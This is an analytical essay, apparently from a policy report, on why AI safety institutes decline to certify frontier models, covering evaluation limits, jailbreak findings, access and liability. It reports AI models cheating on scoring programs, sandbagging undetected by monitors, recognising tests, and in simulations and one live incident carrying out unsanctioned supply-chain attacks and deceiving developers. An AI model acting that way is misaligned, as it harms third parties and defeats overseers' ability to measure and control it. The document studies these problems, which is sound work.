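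Software engineers have long known about these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, acknowledged the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability through statistical testing. Yet regulators certify aircraft that depend on software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours did not cover software faults, and certifiers instead checked whether the developers had followed good practice. Under draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, by contrast, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its test results, which in practice meant having separate safety mechanisms as well.

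Statistics alone therefore cannot explain why AI evaluators decline to issue certificates, and statistics are not among the four reasons the evaluators gave in 2023 and 2024. When statistics are not enough, aviation regulators can rely on agreed good practice, a fixed design and a known use. AI evaluators lack most of these.

### What the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet left unknown

The joint British and American report of 2024 is a useful case because it gives the results in unusual detail. It compares an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. The upgraded model is now far behind the best ones, but judging safety from test scores would be about as hard for a newer model.

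| Test | Size | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber, technical non-expert level | 29 tasks | 90% | 82% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | 14 tasks | 36% | 29% |
| US cyber | 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| US AI development | 9 tasks | 57% | 48% |
| UK software engineering | 6 types of task | 66% | 64% |
| UK general reasoning | 6 types of task | 47% | 35% |

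In the cyber tests, the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. In the AI development tasks, it had to improve a machine-learning program, with scores set so that 0% was the starting point and 100% the best human result.

Many of the differences are small. The gap at apprentice level is five tasks against four, and the gap in the American cyber test is 13 against 14. In AI development, US AISI did not find a statistically significant improvement over the previous Claude. No model solved any of the American cyber challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

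The biology results come from US AISI alone, which used five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical research, 1,166 in all. With the help of software tools, the model did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables and did significantly worse on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning the cloning of DNA.

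These scores give some reassurance, because releasing a model that is hardly better than the ones people already have adds little to U. But this comparison does not show that the old models were safe. A developer could also use the same argument to justify a long series of small steps that add up to a large increase in ability. The institutes also warned that their comparisons were not reliable, partly because they had adapted their software to work well with Claude.

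The safeguard results were less reassuring. AISI tried an attack it had developed for the previous Claude, without adapting it to the new one. On a set of requests for help with crimes, the new model complied 71.8% of the time at the first attempt and with 85.3% of the requests within five attempts. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the model would have complied with 99.8% of the requests within five attempts. It must have refused some of them fairly consistently, so the average does not describe its behaviour on any particular request. On another set of harmful requests, it complied with 97.8% within five attempts.

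AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. However, the institutes had tested only the technical protections built into the system. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, points out that companies have other ways to prevent misuse and that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". A company might, for example, notice a suspicious account and close it.

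A certifier would have known even less about the rest of the calculation. The institutes did not estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, or how much damage they could do. The certifier would have had to estimate U from quiz scores and results on hacking puzzles. US AISI wrote that studies of people doing practical laboratory work could better indicate the model's real-world impact, and that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons.

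The list of routes was also incomplete. AISI had identified nine cyber skills relevant to risk but tested six, leaving out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure. None of its tasks reached the top two of its six skill levels, which represent the abilities of nation states. The institutes recorded these gaps openly, often as suggestions for future work.

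### How far safeguards have improved

Some safeguards have become much harder to defeat since then. The fortyfold improvement that DSIT announced in December 2025 comes from comparing two models released six months apart. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse on the older model, and over seven hours on the newer one. The jailbreaks had success rates of 98% and 89%, respectively.

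The improvement is very uneven. AISI gave these examples of the expert time it needed:

- For one model, 10 minutes for requests unrelated to biology, but five hours for biological ones.
- For two recent models from different companies, 30 minutes for one and more than ten times as long for the other, on the same type of biological request.
- For an open-weight model, 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended model that the company keeps on its own computers.

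Open-weight models are a particular problem because users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

More capable models are not automatically better protected. Using data from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort and money a company had put into its defences mattered most. A certifier therefore could not infer how well a model resists one type of request from its general ability, or from a good result on a different type.

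It is also difficult to turn seven hours into a probability. Most people who are merely curious would give up, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, but a determined group with the right skills could do the work in one working day. If the group shares its jailbreak, others can use it almost immediately. How long the jailbreak remains useful depends on how quickly the company discovers it and responds, which expert time alone does not measure. AISI also cautioned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

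Even excellent safeguards on one model protect the public only for a limited time. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so other developers can eventually reproduce a dangerous ability and release it with weaker protection. AISI argues that safeguards are worthwhile because they delay this long enough for defenders to use the technology first and prepare for its misuse. A certifier who approved a model because of its safeguards would have to estimate the length of that delay, which depends on companies the certifier has not examined.

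## Why a test can understate a model and go out of date

The calculations so far have assumed that evaluators know a model's ability. In practice, a capability score measures what one team could get out of one version of a model with the tools, money and time it had. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the test may have been poor. Most capability scores are therefore lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps a good deal more.

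A certifier would need an upper bound on what a model can do. To approve a model on the grounds that it cannot break into a well-defended network, the certifier has to know that nobody will get it to do so after release, even people with more time and money than the evaluators.

### What holds a model back in a test

Tests sometimes understate a model's abilities for mundane reasons. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of its own tests, which turned up refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a hacking task or types a command in the wrong format scores zero on it, but that score is weak evidence of how well the model can hack.

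Tests can also understate a model on long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the record of its own steps eventually outgrows that limit. Evaluators can get round this with compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier steps and carries on from the summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used compaction whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). An evaluator who leaves compaction out may measure how much text the model can take in at once instead of its ability.

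A short test window can also cause evaluators to understate a model's abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test that model before release and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. Evaluators can start many such runs at once, but three days is too short to finish one, use what they learned to fix their set-up, and finish another.

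People who use the model after its release have months to write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and to share it with each other. AISI acknowledged that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve on its Zero Energy results. In Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI describes those results as the models' minimum capabilities, even though the better model had won every time.

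### Computing budgets

Evaluators have measured the computing budget more carefully than the other limits. Models work through a task by producing text, so evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt. The cap keeps the test affordable and makes models easier to compare. It did little harm until late 2025, because most models got stuck early and more tokens only added to the cost.

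AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, each tested older and newer models on some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

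The success rate rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. An evaluator who stops while the success rate is still rising has not found the model's limit.

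AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other subjects. AISI raised each model's token budget step by step and recorded how its score changed on seven sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The cybersecurity tasks were 71 short hacking puzzles and "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens for a puzzle and 100 million for the network. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covered the briefing on 3 July.

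AISI summarized the puzzle results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government that relied on tests with the smaller token budget would have underestimated both how capable the best models were and how fast they were improving.

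A token cap understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI compared its puzzles with software tasks from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and found that the number of tokens a model needs is proportional to the time a person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which in cybersecurity tend to be the complete attacks that most worry governments. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

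The 50-million-token cap that AISI had used for its puzzles soon became too low. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run of Zero Energy, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the earlier cap, at least half of those runs would have ended before the model succeeded and been counted as failures.

### Where a bigger budget makes little difference

The effect varies widely by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. The gains in the table are averages over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

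| Set of tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
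| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. When AISI counted from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software sets by about 25%. In medicine, extra tokens made almost no difference from any starting point. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

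A score can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. Most scores fell when the models had no feedback and the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. In medicine, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who can't tell which answer is right would get less from the model than its score suggests. Someone attacking a network finds out whether each attempt worked, so counting any right answer is more realistic for cyber tests.

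### One range, several versions

The Last Ones also shows how a result can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different points in its development. The April 2026 result of 3 successes in 10 attempts came from the earlier checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that the newer one had finished the attack in 6 of 10.

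Ten attempts are too few to prove much on their own, because a gap at least this wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), which makes a real improvement much more likely. A certificate based on the April test would have described a model that its developer had already improved.

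Other companies have been catching up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI also estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A finding that only one closely guarded model has a dangerous ability may therefore stop being true after about half a year.

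Evaluators have to keep building harder tests, and these go out of date as well. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. When it published the results in December, two models had already solved it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, as Engadget reported. Once every strong model passes a test, the test cannot show which are more dangerous or by how much.

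### How to count cheating

Models sometimes pass a test in ways evaluators did not intend, such as finding the answer in a file or tampering with the program that scores them. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators have to decide how to count a run that involved cheating, and their choice can change the result greatly.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks in a test. It solves the task honestly in 40, passes by cheating in 30 and fails in the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% if they exclude the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if they count every pass as a success.

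METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, are a much more dramatic case. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. The values differ because METR counted the model's cheating differently for each. The gap is so wide because a model's success rate usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in that rate changes the time horizon a lot. METR had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger values are very rough.

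None of the three values is simply correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The cheating would probably matter more to a certifier than the score, because a model that breaks into the scoring program has shown that it has the skill to do so and is willing to use it. But if the rule were to refuse any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's approval would depend on how its cheating attempts were counted.

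### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is trying to pass, but a model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Test environments contain clues such as invented company names, oddly tidy files and tools that respond implausibly. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw inside one of its sandboxes. Despite AISI's first attempts to hide the information, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

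A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it believes nothing in the simulation is real. It could also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected by monitoring systems, though only in tests where OpenAI had pushed the model to evade those systems. OpenAI did not report Astra doing so of its own accord.

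Apollo Research measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test. Across six test environments built to provoke deception or sabotage, this happened in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. For the older GPT-5.5, the rate was 27.7% at very high effort. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

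These percentages reflect only what the model wrote, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than its predecessor does, so the lack of any mention of a test is now weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise one. Writing "this may be a test" also doesn't prove that the thought changed what the model did next.

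How often a model shows awareness of being tested also depends on the test material. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool, replayed each one up to the last step and let Astra continue from there. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. The figure was 0.76% in the original work, which several different models had done. OpenAI also gave another model pairs of original and replayed records and asked it to pick the original, and it chose the replay 42.6% of the time. It would choose a perfect replay 50% of the time, so these were fairly convincing, but Astra still seems to have noticed some difference.

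### What AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra predict

A model's recognition that it is being tested is hardest to deal with in a propensity evaluation, which measures what the model chooses to do. The most informative recent example is AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. AISI based the tests on real incidents in which AI agents that were asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise attacked outside targets instead.

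AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, including the replies to Astra's commands, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. The scenario was a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

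In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. Astra carried one out in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Changing a few words in a prompt can change a propensity rate thirtyfold. OpenAI had published earlier results from AISI's testing in which Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI rewrote the task to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, which suggests that AISI changed the scenarios or its way of counting between the two.

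Astra also tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of runs. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes went ahead on that basis, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Neither of the older models ever asked, according to Help Net Security. Some of these attacks might not have happened if a person had been there to say no.

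OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In one, it gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in an off-limits part of the system. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In the replays of staff tasks, Astra had 34 actions flagged as seriously misaligned, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI cautioned that Astra's zero in the planted-target test did not show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere, and AISI's simulations support that caution. The planted-target test and AISI's simulations both measured whether a model would go beyond its permitted targets during a cyber exercise, yet a certifier who had only one of them would have picked a different model as the safer depending on which one it was.

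AISI measured the 29.2% attack rate within its own scenario, so the figure can't be used as a forecast for ordinary use. Hardly any customers set an impossible hacking challenge with the internet left on, and those who do will normally have the classifiers running. Nobody has measured how common the scenario is, but if one session in 10,000 resembled it and the model behaved the same way, about 3 sessions in 100,000 would include such an attack. If one session in 100 resembled it, about 3 in 1,000 would.

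AISI also found that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. But according to OpenAI's account, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated in earlier incidents, before going beyond their instructions. A model that behaves well whenever it believes the consequences are real could therefore still cause harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

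One of those incidents happened at AISI itself in late July 2026, when agents in its cyber tests had access to the live internet and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed. AISI wrote in its technical paper, which Willison quoted on his weblog, that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

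The simulations therefore have some predictive value, because the kind of behaviour they describe has already occurred outside a simulation, under conditions much like those in which companies and governments test their models. This is a good reason to isolate such tests properly and to keep the classifiers on wherever possible. But a certifier can't use the simulations to work out how often a model would fail in public use.

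### Better tests, and what money cannot buy

Supporters of certification could reply that this science is young and improving quickly. Governments have started to agree on methods. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. The network includes government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, among them AISI and CAISI. Its members had worked towards the list with companies and technical organisations in San Diego the previous December, and they met again in Seoul in July to continue the work.

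In October AISI set out its own priorities, which Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described as technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. AISI presented them as the practices AI companies most urgently need and gave a plan to develop them with industry and others.

This work should make results easier to compare and harder to misread, and a certifier would need both. But it is still far from a standard that a model can pass or fail. The February list covers automated evaluations, the lightest tier of testing in AISI's scheme, and agreeing on how to run a test doesn't settle what score is acceptable. AISI's October plan concerns practices that companies and evaluators mostly have yet to work out.

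More money would largely fix the problem of small computing budgets. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 puzzles would cost around $3,500 per model, and a 25-fold increase in the token limit would raise that to no more than about $90,000. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens don't help a model solve new tasks. Additional staff could also read the records of each run for cheating and broken tools, build new ranges sooner and repeat the tests whenever a company changes its model.

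More money cannot make a 42-hour run finish in an afternoon, and the length of the test window depends largely on when the company grants access and when it wants to release the model. AISI hopes to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help, but a forecast adds its own uncertainty. Past a certain point, evaluators also learn less from a larger budget than it seems. A score that has stopped rising is good evidence that more tokens will not help with that set-up, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that different scaffolding or tools might start it rising again. Larger budgets can therefore raise the evaluators' lower bound on what the model can do, but they cannot establish the upper bound a certifier needs.

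Models recognizing that they are being tested may be the hardest problem to fix, because the most convincing test environment is a real one, and testing there is dangerous. When AISI's agents had access to the live internet, they attacked real people. AISI then moved to a complete simulation, which was safe, but Astra noticed mistakes in it. Better simulations will narrow the gap with real environments, but more capable models will probably also get better at finding the remaining flaws.

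Money would help least with failures that nobody has thought of. AISI wrote its supply-chain scenarios after real agents had carried out such attacks. Before then, a well-funded evaluator could have run thousands of careful tests on the same models without testing for a supply-chain attack.

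## Powers, liability and dependence on the companies

However good their tests, AISI and CAISI can examine models only when companies agree, and they cannot block a release or recall a model. AISI has no legal power to compel access, and giving it one would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the United States, the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI security states that its testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

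According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a company that cooperates only by choice may keep a new model from evaluators until its launch or stay silent about an incident. There is also no guarantee that anyone will act if public evaluators and the company disagree about how safe a model is. The lack of guaranteed action would matter most to a certifier, because if AISI considered a model dangerous and its developer disagreed, the developer's view would prevail. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the Society for Computers & Law notes that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

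AISI has still received a good deal through voluntary access. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order required.

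### A certificate without powers

If AISI issued safety certificates under its present arrangements, companies could choose whether to apply and could drop out if a test was going badly. The public could not tell whether an uncertified model had failed or had never been entered. In theory, buyers could treat the lack of a certificate as a bad sign, which would push companies with safe models to apply, but this works only if nothing else stops a company from applying.

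A company could still release its model if AISI refused to certify it. AISI could publish its reasons to discourage customers, but publicity is a weak sanction when customers want the product, and the company could respond by withholding its next model from AISI. In May 2024, a committee of MPs proposed similar pressure, calling for the next government to name developers who did not submit models for testing, according to Wired-Gov.

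Keeping a certificate up to date would also depend on the company. AISI would need to see each modified version and hear about failures in use, but British law does not require AI companies to report incidents. Even if AISI cancelled a certificate, the model could stay on sale.

These problems do not rule out voluntary certification. Firewall makers can choose whether to seek a Common Criteria certificate, and the scheme cannot take a product off the market. It controls only its own certificates, which is enough as long as important buyers insist on them. CAISI has taken a small step in this direction through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. NIST says the agreement supports evaluating AI during procurement.

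A firewall buyer wants to protect its own network, so it has good reason to insist on a certificate. Many of the people an AI model puts at risk, however, are not its customers. Criminals can plan a cyber-attack on a hospital using a model the hospital has never bought, and they would probably prefer an uncertified one. To protect the hospital, somebody would need power over models whose makers and users do not want a certificate.

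The US government has shown that it can restrict access to AI models without relying on CAISI having any authority over releases. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026, government export restrictions led to two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, going offline worldwide for 18 days.

### Two events in September 2026

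Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave access only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported the following week that AISI had not received the model before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way.

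Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. AISI could still test Fable like anyone else, but that is a poor substitute for testing Mythos when the aim is to find out what the model can do without those blocks.

Without that test, AISI also could not check one of Anthropic's safety claims before launch. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, so AISI had particular reason to examine its successor. Ticong pointed out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though it was also restricted to selected American organisations,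 and asked why Mythos 5.1 was different.

Anthropic gave no explanation. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked it to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation at that stage, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times article.

A likely answer came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.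 All three sources were anonymous, but they included officials from both governments.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Either the US agencies had finished with Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

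Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and it cited Mythos 5.1 as the example. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The accounts of Politico's article in Mint and CNA do not mention a second model, so Kelly probably counted the same case twice. Anthropic declined to comment, and the link between the request and Mythos 5.1 remains an inference, though a strong one.

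The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), without confirmation from the White House or the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request was also the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

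AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence for a research institute, which can learn a lot about where the technology is heading from a selection of models. But a certifier would need the particular model that someone wanted certified, and in September a foreign government could apparently block access to it.

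### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded for a body of its kind. It lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American institute started with far less, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

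AISI said in 2024 that it could not test every released model. By mid-2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to the think tank CEPA. An evaluator can choose the models that matter most, but a certifier has to assess every applicant and reassess a model whenever the company changes it significantly.

The Boeing 737 MAX gives a rough idea of how much work certification could involve. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft before letting it fly again. At about 1,700 working hours per person per year, that would occupy about 35 people for a year, or roughly a third of AISI's technical staff if it has about 100. An AI model could need much less work than an airliner or much more, but AI companies release new versions far more often than Boeing introduces new aircraft.

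Applicants could pay a laboratory for the work, as they do under Common Criteria. This would solve the budget problem but create a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the government supervise such firms by having AISI help set requirements for companies that test AI in critical infrastructure, and having the UK Accreditation Service certify the companies that meet them. The certificate would show that a tester was competent, but not that any particular model was safe.

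### Would a certifier be liable?

AISI's refusal to guarantee the accuracy of its feedback resembles the disclaimers that organisations often use to limit their legal liability. A certificate would tend to increase that liability, because its purpose is to let other people rely on the certifier's judgement. Neither institute has given liability as a reason for refusing to certify models, so the idea that AISI refuses because it fears lawsuits is an inference. The court cases, most of them about aircraft, suggest that the risk of liability is real but limited.

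In 1973 a fire started in a lavatory of a Boeing 707, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline, Varig, and relatives of the victims sued the US government, claiming that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified an aircraft that did not meet the fire rules. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. The regulator had too few staff to check everything, so it relied on manufacturers and checked part of their work. The Court held that the exemption covered its choice of which work to check.

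The protection has limits. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine claimed that regulators had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. CAISI decides for itself what to test, so it would probably have the protection recognised in *Varig*. A certification standard with compulsory steps would make its certificates more credible but would also give injured people a clearer basis for a lawsuit.

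In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the owner of a crashed aircraft sued the regulator that had certified it as airworthy. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the regulator's checks existed to protect the public from careless owners, and the owner remained responsible for his own aircraft. By the same reasoning, an AI company could hardly blame AISI for failing to find a fault in its own model.

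Members of the public are in a stronger position. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a home-built light aircraft crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector who had approved the aircraft, and the flying association that had issued its certificate, owed the passenger a duty of care, but it did not decide whether they had been careless. A disclaimer might not help in such a case, because British legislation prevents government departments, like businesses, from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

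A certifier's liability also depends on the kind of damage. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship continue its voyage, and it sank. The surveyor worked for a classification society, a private body that checks whether ships are fit to sail. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. A patient harmed when a cyber-attack shut down a hospital would therefore probably have a stronger claim against an AI certifier than a company would if it had only lost money. Even the patient's claim could fail, because a criminal deliberately caused the harm and English courts rarely hold one party responsible for another's crime.

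Parliament could remove much of the remaining liability risk by law. It has already protected the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, from most claims for damages unless the authority acts in bad faith. Legislators would have to consider liability if they created an AI certifier, but they could give the certifier similar protection, so liability is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

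### False assurance

A mistaken or misunderstood certificate can be worse than none, because people may take fewer precautions once they have one. For example, a bank might skip its own checks on an AI model because the government has certified it against misuse by hackers, although the certificate does not cover leaks of customers' data, which may be the bank's main worry. Raconteur advised firms in regulated industries to assess AI systems as they would any other high-risk infrastructure, however much they trust the supplier. It also noted that safety institutes in different countries use different methods, which some critics see as a reason not to declare any model safe or unsafe based on such tests.

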